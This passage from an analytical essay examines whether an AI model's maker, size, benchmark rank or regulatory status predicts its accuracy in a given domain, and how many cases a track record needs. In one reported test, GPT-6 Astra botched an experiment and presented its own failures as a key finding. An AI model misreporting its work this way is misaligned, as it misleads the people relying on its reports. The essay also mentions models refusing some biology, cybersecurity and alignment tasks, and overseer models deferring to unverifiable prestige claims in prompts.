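Changing an answer is a good thing if the answer was wrong. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the rate at which a model abandons right answers, and b the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. The change in its accuracy is then

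(1 − a)b − ah,

which is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts out 90% accurate must therefore be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. In one of Tang and Lin's tests, the specialist also gave a short argument. GPT-4o-mini began with 91.8% of its answers right, corrected 70.0% of its errors and abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers. The result was

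0.082 × 0.700 − 0.918 × 0.277 ≈ −0.197,

a loss of almost 20 percentage points. The model was quite good at choosing which answers to change, but it had so few errors to correct that it would have done better to ignore the specialist.

Most of that loss came from the disagreement rather than the label. To isolate the label's effect, the researchers gave the anonymous assistant and the specialist the same argument. Three models still changed their answers more often when the argument came from the specialist, by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points. In four newer models, the average effect was 2.0 points. One of these, Claude Opus 4.8, hardly changed its answers when the disagreement came without an argument. Prestige seems to have less effect on recent models, but the comparison is loose because Tang and Lin tested them on fewer questions and with different prompts.

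They also tried telling the models about the specialist's reliability. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

| How the prompt described the other assistant | GPT-5.6-terra | Grok-4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist with a good record | 15.2% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| Specialist | 13.6% | 8.0% | 4.6% | 7.8% | 7.4% |
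| Specialist who might be mistaken | 9.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

Mentioning a track record made all five models more likely to give way, significantly so in two. But the record was only a claim in the prompt, which the models couldn't check, and whoever writes the prompt can claim anything. For an AI overseer, a stated track record is no better than a stated title unless the overseer can look it up somewhere the other system doesn't control.

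Human titles affect models even more. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that nine friends, nine experts or nine other AI models had all given a particular answer. On their own, the models got about 11% of questions wrong on a reading-comprehension test. That rose only to 16.0% when nine AI models had supposedly endorsed the wrong answer, but to 36.5% when nine experts had. When a human expert and an AI model disagreed, the four models seldom changed their original answers, but 81% to 95% of the changes they made were towards the expert.

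A model's response also depends on the endorser's rank. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 fairly small open models on exam questions, adding a line such as "A [persona] thinks the answer is [X]". Without an endorsement, a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of a set of medical questions right. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. A physician's endorsement of the right answer raised its accuracy by 38.1 points.

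The models treated credentials as evidence, which is generally reasonable, since physicians know more medicine than first-year students. Goldman would allow a novice to do the same. But the models relied heavily on a title in a prompt, with no sign that the physician existed.

These experiments varied titles and expertise. Among the studies of AI judges, only Saraf and colleagues and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* used the names of models, and their results differ on how much the names matter. There is therefore much stronger evidence that AI systems respond to prestige than that they respond to a developer's reputation. Bajaj and Tiganj's results also point to a danger of too little deference. An overseer that takes a human expert's word over another AI model's, whatever their records, will be wrong more often in any domain where the model is more accurate.

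### What the legal thresholds measure

Recent laws on advanced AI select models and firms by size rather than by name. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold.

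A rule of thumb shows what the European and Californian thresholds count. Training a language model takes about six operations for each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

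This is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The calculation would give the same result if the model got every question wrong.

The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, using criteria that include its number of parameters, benchmark performance and number of registered users. Size and benchmark performance are also part of a developer's reputation. In a study by Chu and colleagues, students went along more readily with a system when they read that a large company had built it with a great deal of data. Under these laws, size and benchmark performance are instead reasons to watch a developer more closely.

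One defence of the thresholds is that they are meant to select for risk, not to certify accuracy. A regulator needs a test that works before a model has done any harm, and a developer knows how much computing power it has used before anyone outside has seen the model's answers. A record of accuracy might not identify the dangerous models. A model that reliably finds security flaws is more dangerous than one that usually fails, so greater accuracy in that domain is a reason for more concern.

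There is also a case for the revenue thresholds, since they spare small firms the cost of compliance and a large firm's failures are likely to affect more people. The heaviest duties can make sense even for the firms with the most to lose from a bad name, because the fear of losing customers gives a firm less reason to prevent harm to outsiders, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, than harm to its customers.

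Size and revenue are imprecise measures of risk, and a developer could presumably build a dangerous model while staying below both thresholds. More importantly for deference, a user cannot judge a model's accuracy by whether it falls above or below them. The duties mostly concern assessing and reporting serious risks, so a large firm's model can meet them all and still give legal advice as bad as that of a small firm's model that is exempt.

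People might mistake compliance with the AI Act for evidence that a model is accurate. If a certification label can raise trust in a system among people who haven't seen the audit, a developer's statement that its model complies with the Act could do the same, even if nobody has tested the model's answers in the user's domain. Relying on that statement would be a serious mistake for a public body choosing a model to sort benefit claims or summarise patients' records. The body needs to know how often the model will be right on those cases, and a threshold designed to pick out dangerous models doesn't measure that.

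Regulators use evidence other than the developer's name when they decide whether a product is fit for a particular job. The AI Act classifies many systems as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, and requires providers to state how accurate these systems are. The FDA authorised IDx-DR, whose maker few patients would have heard of, after looking at a trial of its accuracy.

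## Whether name, size and benchmark rank predict accuracy in a domain

Students moved further towards a system's scores when they read that Meta had built it, and AI models deferred more often to an assistant with an impressive title. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on how well reputation predicts accuracy. If a model's maker, size and benchmark rank predict how often it will be right about contracts or eye photographs, a user who relies on them is following the evidence and saves the cost of an audit.

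### Predicting one benchmark from others

The strongest support for relying on reputation comes from benchmark scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. Developers and outside testers had published only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores, and the researchers tested whether these could predict the rest.

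Their method, BenchPress, describes each model by two numbers and each benchmark by two more, which set how much the benchmark depends on each of the model's. In simplified form, if s is the model's score as a fraction,

log(s / (1 − s)) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂,

where the a's belong to the model and the b's to the benchmark. The logarithm keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. For example, a model with the numbers 1.2 and 0.8, taking a benchmark with the numbers 1 and 0.5, gets 1.6 on the right-hand side, which corresponds to a score of 83%. To find the numbers, BenchPress starts from a guess. It holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it fits the models' numbers to the known scores, then does the reverse, and repeats this until the fit stops improving.

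When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores, half of BenchPress's predictions fell within 4.6 points of the true scores. They also tested it on 27 new models, giving it five scores for each model and otherwise only data from before that model's release. The typical error was 4.8 points. Allowing a five-point margin on the true scores, the predictions ranked 92.1% of model pairs correctly on a given benchmark.

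Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The developer's name also has some support as a guide. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite Greg Burnham's analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Burnham found one component for general ability and another that depended on the developer, which suggests that each firm's models have characteristic strengths. For example, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering benchmarks.

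However, BenchPress predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, and none of its 133 columns contains a user's own cases. Benchmarks share many features that everyday work lacks, such as clear instructions and easily marked answers. Developers also train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind, which could raise many scores together without making the models much better at anything else. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers and testers produced the scores under different conditions, and that BenchPress predicts what the public table implies, which may differ from the results of a controlled test.

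Even a strong correlation also becomes less useful when the models are close together, as they usually are when someone is choosing among the leaders. Suppose the correlation between benchmark scores and accuracy in some domain is r across all models, and the leaders' benchmark scores are only u times as spread out as everyone's. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation among the leaders is

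ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.25, it falls to 0.46. A buyer could then be confident that a leading model is better than a mediocre one but have little idea which leading model is best for her.

### From benchmarks to work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that by early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched human experts on GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from many occupations. But when Epoch's Anson Ho gave leading models three tasks from his own job, they failed all three. One model copied an article into a publishing tool but made up the footnotes. Ho attributes the gap to benchmarks' need for tasks that are quick to run and mark, which excludes much of what makes real work difficult. Three tasks chosen and judged by one person can't show how large the gap is, but Epoch has since run a bigger test.

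*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test in which six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, researching data centres and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and it had one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch's staff marked the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top, each meeting 65% of the criteria. Their benchmark index scores at the time were also close, at 166 and 169, so the index had been a good guide.

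The index was a poor guide a month later. Hong (2026) tested the two models' successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* They again roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* with the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards".

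Despite the average of 65%, Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every October task if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A reader who accepted that report because of OpenAI's name would have formed a false belief about those models.

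Epoch's result comes from one organisation and few tasks, so a 17-point gap could easily be several points too large or too small. Another test put the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks in 11 domains, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Both scores were lower because the models or their safety filters refused some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. A refusal fails a user who needs the work done, but it can't mislead her as a wrong answer can.

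Both tests may be right, since they cover different work. If so, the tie on Epoch's index is a fair summary of the two models, but it doesn't help a firm choose between them for a particular job. GDPx's overall ranking also has this problem, because Kan and colleagues describe its top-ranked model as bad at software engineering.

The index has predicted performance better in other comparisons. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place on it with 169. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project as well as a paid professional did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic published Remote Labor Index scores of about 21% for both models.

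Small differences between domains can also reorder models that are far from the frontier. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system that ranks models on a task using only a description of it. The models take turns writing questions, answering them and marking one another's answers. The study built four domains from scratch. Three models each came first in at least one domain, and the overall leader came first in only one.

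The model rankings in the four domains barely agreed. Apartsin and Aperstein compared them using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.19 across the four domains, so the rankings for two domains put a pair of models in the same order only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

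That is probably too pessimistic for a buyer in late 2026. The models were mostly small and old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Other parts of the study used only 40 questions per domain, few enough for chance alone to reorder models that are about equally good. AI judges marked the answers, although their scores agreed closely with the correct answers where these were available.

Newer models apparently judge research proposals no better than older ones. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, in 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near 50% and one scored below it.

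With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score within about five points of 50%, so the test can't show that the newer models are worse than the old leader, or that any model is worse than guessing. But it also gives no sign that a model near the top of the general rankings can judge proposals well. A laboratory that let such a model choose its next project because of those rankings would have no evidence that this was better than choosing at random.

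### How much a leaderboard place means

A high place on a leaderboard is partly luck, even if the benchmark matches the user's work perfectly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Among the 173 entries in their snapshot, two tied for first with 79.2%. If the problems are a random sample of such work, a score like that has a standard error of

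√(0.792 × 0.208 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points.

Models a point or two apart could therefore easily change places on another 500 problems.

The winner's score is also likely to be too high. Suppose ten models would each solve 78% of all such problems. On any set of 500, some will score higher than that by chance, and if their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score nearly 81% on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The effect is smaller in practice because real models tend to fail on the same problems, but it grows when developers submit many versions.

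Xu and colleagues estimated the effect by drawing about 270 problems at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranking all the models again. They did this 5,000 times. The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the model in third place came first in 26.4%. They estimated the leaders' true score at about 78.3%, which is 0.9 points below their leaderboard score. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

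They then gave each model a range of plausible ranks and grouped models whose ranges overlapped. Thirteen models ended up in the top tier. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier. Narrowing 173 models to 13 is still useful, but the benchmark gives a buyer little basis for choosing the first-place model over the other 12.

Xu and colleagues consider what would happen with more problems of the same kind, but a user's problems will usually differ somewhat from the benchmark's, and a ranking may then change for other reasons. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 149 teams built AI agents to help maintain industrial equipment. The organisers ranked the entries on public tasks and again on hidden ones.

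For planning, the correlation between teams' public and hidden-task rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For carrying out the tasks, it was −0.13 across 13 teams. With so few teams, the true figure for carrying out the tasks could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive. The planning result is firmer. A good public rank carried over to some extent, but scores fell by an average of 11.3 points on the hidden tasks, so even a user who had correctly picked a better planner would have expected too much of it.

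The competition ranked whole agents, whereas reputation usually attaches to the model inside. A deployer surrounds the model with software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions, known as a scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. They measured reliability as

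variance from lasting differences / (variance from lasting differences + variance from noise),

so a value of 1 means that the ranking is free of noise. For complete systems it was between 0.94 and 0.99. For the underlying models it was between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models do well with one scaffold and badly with another.

Adding tasks to a benchmark can't remove the noise that comes from pairing particular models with particular scaffolds. If models and model-scaffold combinations contribute equally to the differences in scores, and a benchmark uses two scaffolds, the reliability of its model ranking can't exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2), or about 0.67, however many tasks it has. In Hardy and colleagues' data, even an infinite number of tasks would have raised reliability by no more than about 0.1.

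They found that spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75. For judging which model is better in general, standing across many benchmarks is therefore better evidence than rank on one. But a hospital that buys an AI system gets the model together with a particular scaffold, and a test of that combination is a better guide to how it will perform than the model's name.

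### Whether larger models are more reliable

Leading developers seldom publish the size of their models, so most users can only guess it from the price or the product range. Anthropic, for instance, sells Sonnet for less than Opus, so Sonnet is presumably smaller. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists scores on long tasks in banking, corporate law and consulting. Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5%, Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%, each with a margin of error of nearly five points. Sonnet and Opus are too close to separate, but the scores show no advantage from whatever extra size Opus has.

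*AA-Omniscience* (2025) provides more direct evidence because it measures a model's factual knowledge separately from its tendency to guess. For the study, Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis asked models 6,000 factual questions in six domains. Larger models tended to get more questions right, but when they lacked the answer, they were not consistently more likely to decline to give one. Claude 4.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest model, was the least likely of those tested to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Models from three laboratories led in the six domains, so the best choice depended on the subject.

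Someone who defers to a model needs to know what share of its answers are right, and a benchmark that counts only correct answers can misrank models on that measure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that on most benchmarks a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, so a model can raise its score by guessing whenever it is unsure. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own small models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

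| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

o4-mini ranks first by correct answers, but a user who believed every answer she was given would be right almost twice as often with the other model. Both models are now old and the questions were unusually hard, so the percentages don't apply to current models in ordinary use. Any ranking that ignores wrong answers can still mislead in the same way.

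Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, so a user who can't find out anything else about two models has some reason to prefer the larger one. But she shouldn't assume that it will flag the questions it is likely to get wrong.

A famous developer does not guarantee a better model. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GLM-5.2, from the Chinese firm Z.ai, above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on long office projects. Anthropic's two entries ranked above both. A buyer who considered only famous developers would have found Anthropic's models but missed Z.ai's.

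### Two products from established firms

Buyers of specialised products often know the seller much better than the model. Epic, a leading American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much about its accuracy.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would score 50%. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an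 alert for 18% of all stays. About one in eight alerts was for a patient who had sepsis.

Epic disputed the study, and part of the difference came from how each side defined the onset of sepsis. In 2022 Epic released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, effectively accepting that accuracy at one hospital doesn't automatically carry over to another. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found another problem with the original model. It did well when predictions from late in a patient's stay were included, but scored only 53% on predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. It had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Neither study tested the revised model, so their figures shouldn't count against it.

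The second case is legal research. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have supplied lawyers with cases and statutes for decades, and both have added AI tools that answer questions from their databases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) tested these tools and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The rate was 17% for LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, 33% for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool and 43% for GPT-4.

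A lawyer who relied on the publishers' reputations would have correctly expected their tools to hallucinate less often than GPT-4. But she could not have known that one publisher's tool went wrong about twice as often as the other's. If she had believed LexisNexis's advertising, which promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, she would also have badly underestimated both tools' error rates.

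Both publishers have since released new tools, and general models have improved. In October 2025, the testing firm Vals AI published a comparison of ChatGPT with three newer legal research products. All four were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for lawyers. In that test, a specialist name predicted almost no gain in accuracy over a general model. The test included no products from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so a lawyer choosing between their current tools can't use it to update the Stanford figures.

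### The same rank with a different error rate

A model can keep its name and rank while its error rate changes. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 65.5% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Anthropic later re-released it with a new safety filter that passes some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score fell to 54.8%, though Fable 5 still ranked first. Part of the fall may be chance, since the June score had a margin of error of about six points. The model's results on professional tasks such as legal work hardly changed, so its record would have needed revising for software engineering but not for those tasks.

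The gap is wider between benchmarks. The leaders in Xu and colleagues' snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public, solved 79.2%. On code that companies had kept private, the best system in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) solved 38.8%. That system used Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models available, so a weak model can't explain the difference. The private problems may have been harder, and there were only ten. Still, a company that used the public score to predict how a top-ranked model would do on its own software problems could have overestimated the model's success rate by a factor of two.

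Fable 5.2's results from November 2026 vary just as much. It met about 82% of the criteria in Epoch's tasks but completed none of the tasks to an employee's standard. It matched or beat a professional on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and it scored 16.4% on GDPx. Because it was at or near the top of all three lists, a buyer who knew only its rank couldn't have predicted which of these figures would be closest to its performance on her own work.

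A buyer can therefore use reputation to draw up a shortlist of models. BenchPress's predictions and Xu and colleagues' tiers both suggest that this works well, and for a task where errors do little harm, any model on the list will probably do. Reputation seldom identifies the best model on the list for a given domain, as Epoch's tasks and the two legal tools show. It never supplies an error rate, which a user needs to decide how far to defer. For example, a client deciding whether to pay a lawyer to check a clause can't tell from the system's leaderboard rank whether it makes enough mistakes to justify the fee.

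## How many cases a record needs, and whether they arrive before the model changes

A track record can provide an error rate, which reputation does not, but collecting enough cases takes time. Developers now replace their leading models every few weeks, so defenders of reputation can object that a version will be going out of use by the time its record is ready. Whether they are right depends partly on how many cases the user needs, which can range from a hundred to hundreds of millions.

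### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has handled 100 cases without an error. That doesn't make its error rate zero, because a system that errs in 1% of cases will get through 100 of them cleanly 37% of the time. In general, if the error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For an error rate of 3% and 100 cases, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A system that erred 3% of the time or more would therefore produce such a record less than one time in 20. Statisticians say that the error rate is below 3% "with 95% confidence". The same calculation for other numbers of cases gives a rule of thumb:

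highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n.

A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 39 times out of 40 when the company asked it to cut a web app's loading times. The observed failure rate is 2.5%, but with only 40 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

A short record is enough for some decisions. The client deciding whether to pay a lawyer $300 to check each contract clause should not pay if the system gets fewer than 3% of clauses wrong, and 100 clauses in a row without a mistake would show that. But 10,000 correct orders from a purchasing agent show only that it gets fewer than 3 in 10,000 wrong. A company that places a million orders a year could still face 300 bad ones, which might be disastrous if each could empty the company's account.

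In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, worked out what this means for self-driving cars. There are about 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles that people drive. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, its developer would need

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. The most that any developer had driven at the time was about 1.3 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish that the cars were safe.

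Ten years later, Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that Waymo's taxis have driven 271 million miles without a driver, which is nearly the required distance. At the human rate, about three people would die over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just be long enough. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo has presumably changed its software many times during those miles, in which case no single version has driven nearly that far.

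Frequent failures take far fewer miles to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where people would have had 203, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Waymo itself reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 instead of 1,026.

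These results make it likely that the cars also kill fewer people, but they don't prove it, because rare fatal crashes may have different causes from common ones. Even an excellent record of ordinary accuracy gives little reassurance to a user who worries mainly about a rare disaster.

### Telling two good models apart

A buyer comparing two models needs more cases than one checking that a single model is good enough. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and another 97%, and the buyer tests each on n separate cases. Chance will move the measured gap between them by a typical amount (its standard error) of

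√((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.03) / n).

Researchers conventionally treat a measured gap as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors wide, since chance alone produces one that wide only 5% of the time. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short in half of all tests. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. With 1,500 cases per model, the standard error is 0.71 points, so the two-point gap is wide enough. The comparison therefore takes about 3,000 cases in all.

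With only 300 cases per model, the buyer would have about one chance in four of detecting the gap. But she may not need to detect it, because if she buys whichever model scores higher, she will choose the better one nearly nine times in ten. The 95% convention protects the public from false claims of superiority, but it is needlessly strict for someone who has to buy one of the two models anyway and would lose little by choosing wrongly.

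### Ten weeks at one clinic

Whether the cases arrive in time depends on how fast their outcomes become known. Hurricane forecasters wait five days at most, but most users wait longer. Suppose a clinic sees 200 cases a week, learns the true outcome in a quarter of them, and has to wait four weeks for each outcome. If it uses a model for ten weeks, it will have outcomes only for cases from the first six:

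200 × 1/4 × (10 − 4) = 300.

If the model was right in 90% of these, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 3.4 percentage points,

so its true accuracy is probably between 86.6% and 93.4%. The table shows how slowly the clinic gets there.

| End of week | Scored cases | Margin of error at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | No record yet |
| 5 | 50 | 8.3 points |
| 6 | 100 | 5.9 points |
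| 8 | 200 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 300 | 3.4 points |

The margin allows only for chance. If the clinic mostly learns the outcomes of patients whom the model referred to a specialist, more cases won't correct the bias. Related cases also tell it less than separate ones. In groups of m cases whose errors have a correlation of r, n cases are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. If the 300 cases were the left and right eyes of 150 patients, with a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth 200, and the margin would be 4.2 points.

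Ten weeks is close to the actual gap between releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's latest release came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, on November 17 (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). The other gaps in the table come from dates in OpenAI's *Changelog* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

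| Line of models | Weeks between releases |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 12, 7, 11, 8, 11 |
| Claude Opus, 4.6 to 5.5 | 10, 6, 8, 9 |
| Claude Fable, 5 to 5.2 | 12, 10 |

The average time between model releases is a little over nine weeks. A clinic that always switched to the newest model on its release day would therefore never have a record of much more than 300 cases, and it would have no record for about the first month with each model.

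But a clinic doesn't have to switch on that day. Customers who use a model through the developer's programming interface (API) can usually choose a version and keep it long after its successor appears. Under Anthropic's retirement dates, most of its current models stay available for at least a year after release. According to OpenAI's list of retirements, GPT-5, released in August 2025, stays available until December 11, 2026, and one version of GPT-4o will have lasted almost two and a half years. In a year with one version, the clinic would collect 2,400 scored cases, enough to measure 90% accuracy to within 1.2 points. If the new version would get two more cases right in every hundred, keeping the old one would mean four avoidable errors a week, but for most of the year the clinic would know fairly precisely how far to trust the answers it gets.

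Twenty such clinics using the same version could pool their cases and have 1,000 in the fifth week, if their patients were similar. Pooling can't shorten the four-week wait. Where an outcome takes a year to appear, no number of clinics could produce a record within ten weeks.

People who use the ChatGPT app have less time than API customers to build a record before the model changes. In OpenAI's API, the name "chat-latest" points to the latest model available in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced the name on May 5 and switched it to a new model four times by October 7, or about every five and a half weeks. At the clinic's pace, each model would have had about 75 scored cases by the time OpenAI replaced it.

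A model can change while its name stays the same. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. When it fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 in March, it told customers that no action was required. An eye clinic would have needed to start a new record in September, and perhaps in March too.

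Testers can also assess a version that customers never get. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 saw it get stuck in unproductive loops and stop before finishing tasks. OpenAI believes that some of these testers did not have the last-minute improvements. That may well be true, but confirming it would require repeating the tests on the released version.

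### Adding the record to the reputation

During the weeks when the clinic has few outcomes or none, it still has to decide how far to accept the model's answers. It can start from the developer's reputation and give the record more weight as cases come in. A simple way to do this is to treat the reputation as a number of imagined cases. Suppose the model's reputation suggests that it will be right about 90% of the time, and the clinic decides that this is worth 20 cases, with 18 right. It then observes 200 real cases, of which the model gets 160 right. Adding the two together gives

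(18 + 160) / (20 + 200) = 178 / 220 ≈ 81%.

Reputation alone suggested 90% and the record alone 80%, so the estimate has moved almost all the way to the record. After n real cases, the weight on reputation is

20 / (20 + n).

The weight on the imagined cases is 100% before any outcomes arrive, 29% after 50 real cases, 9% after 200 and 6% after 300. Laplace's rule is the same method with two imagined cases, one right and one wrong. Jones and colleagues used it to give the students in their experiment an estimate of the assistant's accuracy.

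The choice of 20 needs a justification, since a clinic that chose 2,000 would hardly learn from its own cases at all. The right number depends on how well reputation has predicted accuracy in the domain before. If earlier models with similar reputations had an average accuracy of μ there, with a standard deviation of σ, the reputation is worth about

μ(1 − μ) / σ² − 1

cases. With an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 points, that comes to 20. If the earlier models had all been much alike, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the reputation would be worth 99 cases and would outweigh the clinic's own record until the end of the sixth week. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be worth only eight. The hallucination rates of the two legal publishers' tools differed by 16 points, so in legal research 20 may be generous.

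This partly supports relying on reputation, which should decide how far to defer at first and may deserve considerable weight for weeks. But only the records of earlier models can show how wide the spread is, so anyone who hasn't seen them is guessing how much weight reputation deserves.

The formula also has the weakness of averaging the reputation and the record even when they conflict so badly that one of them must be misleading. If a model with an expected accuracy of 90% gets only ten of its first 20 cases right, the formula gives 70%. A sensible user would suspect that the reputation came from a different kind of task and give it much less weight.

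### What the old version's record is worth

When the clinic does switch, it has a record of the old version, which is probably better evidence about the new one than the developer's general reputation. A simple discount is to count each old case as half. Suppose the old version was right in 270 of 300 cases and the new one in 42 of its first 50. The old record then counts as 135 right out of 150, and with the 20 imagined cases the estimate is

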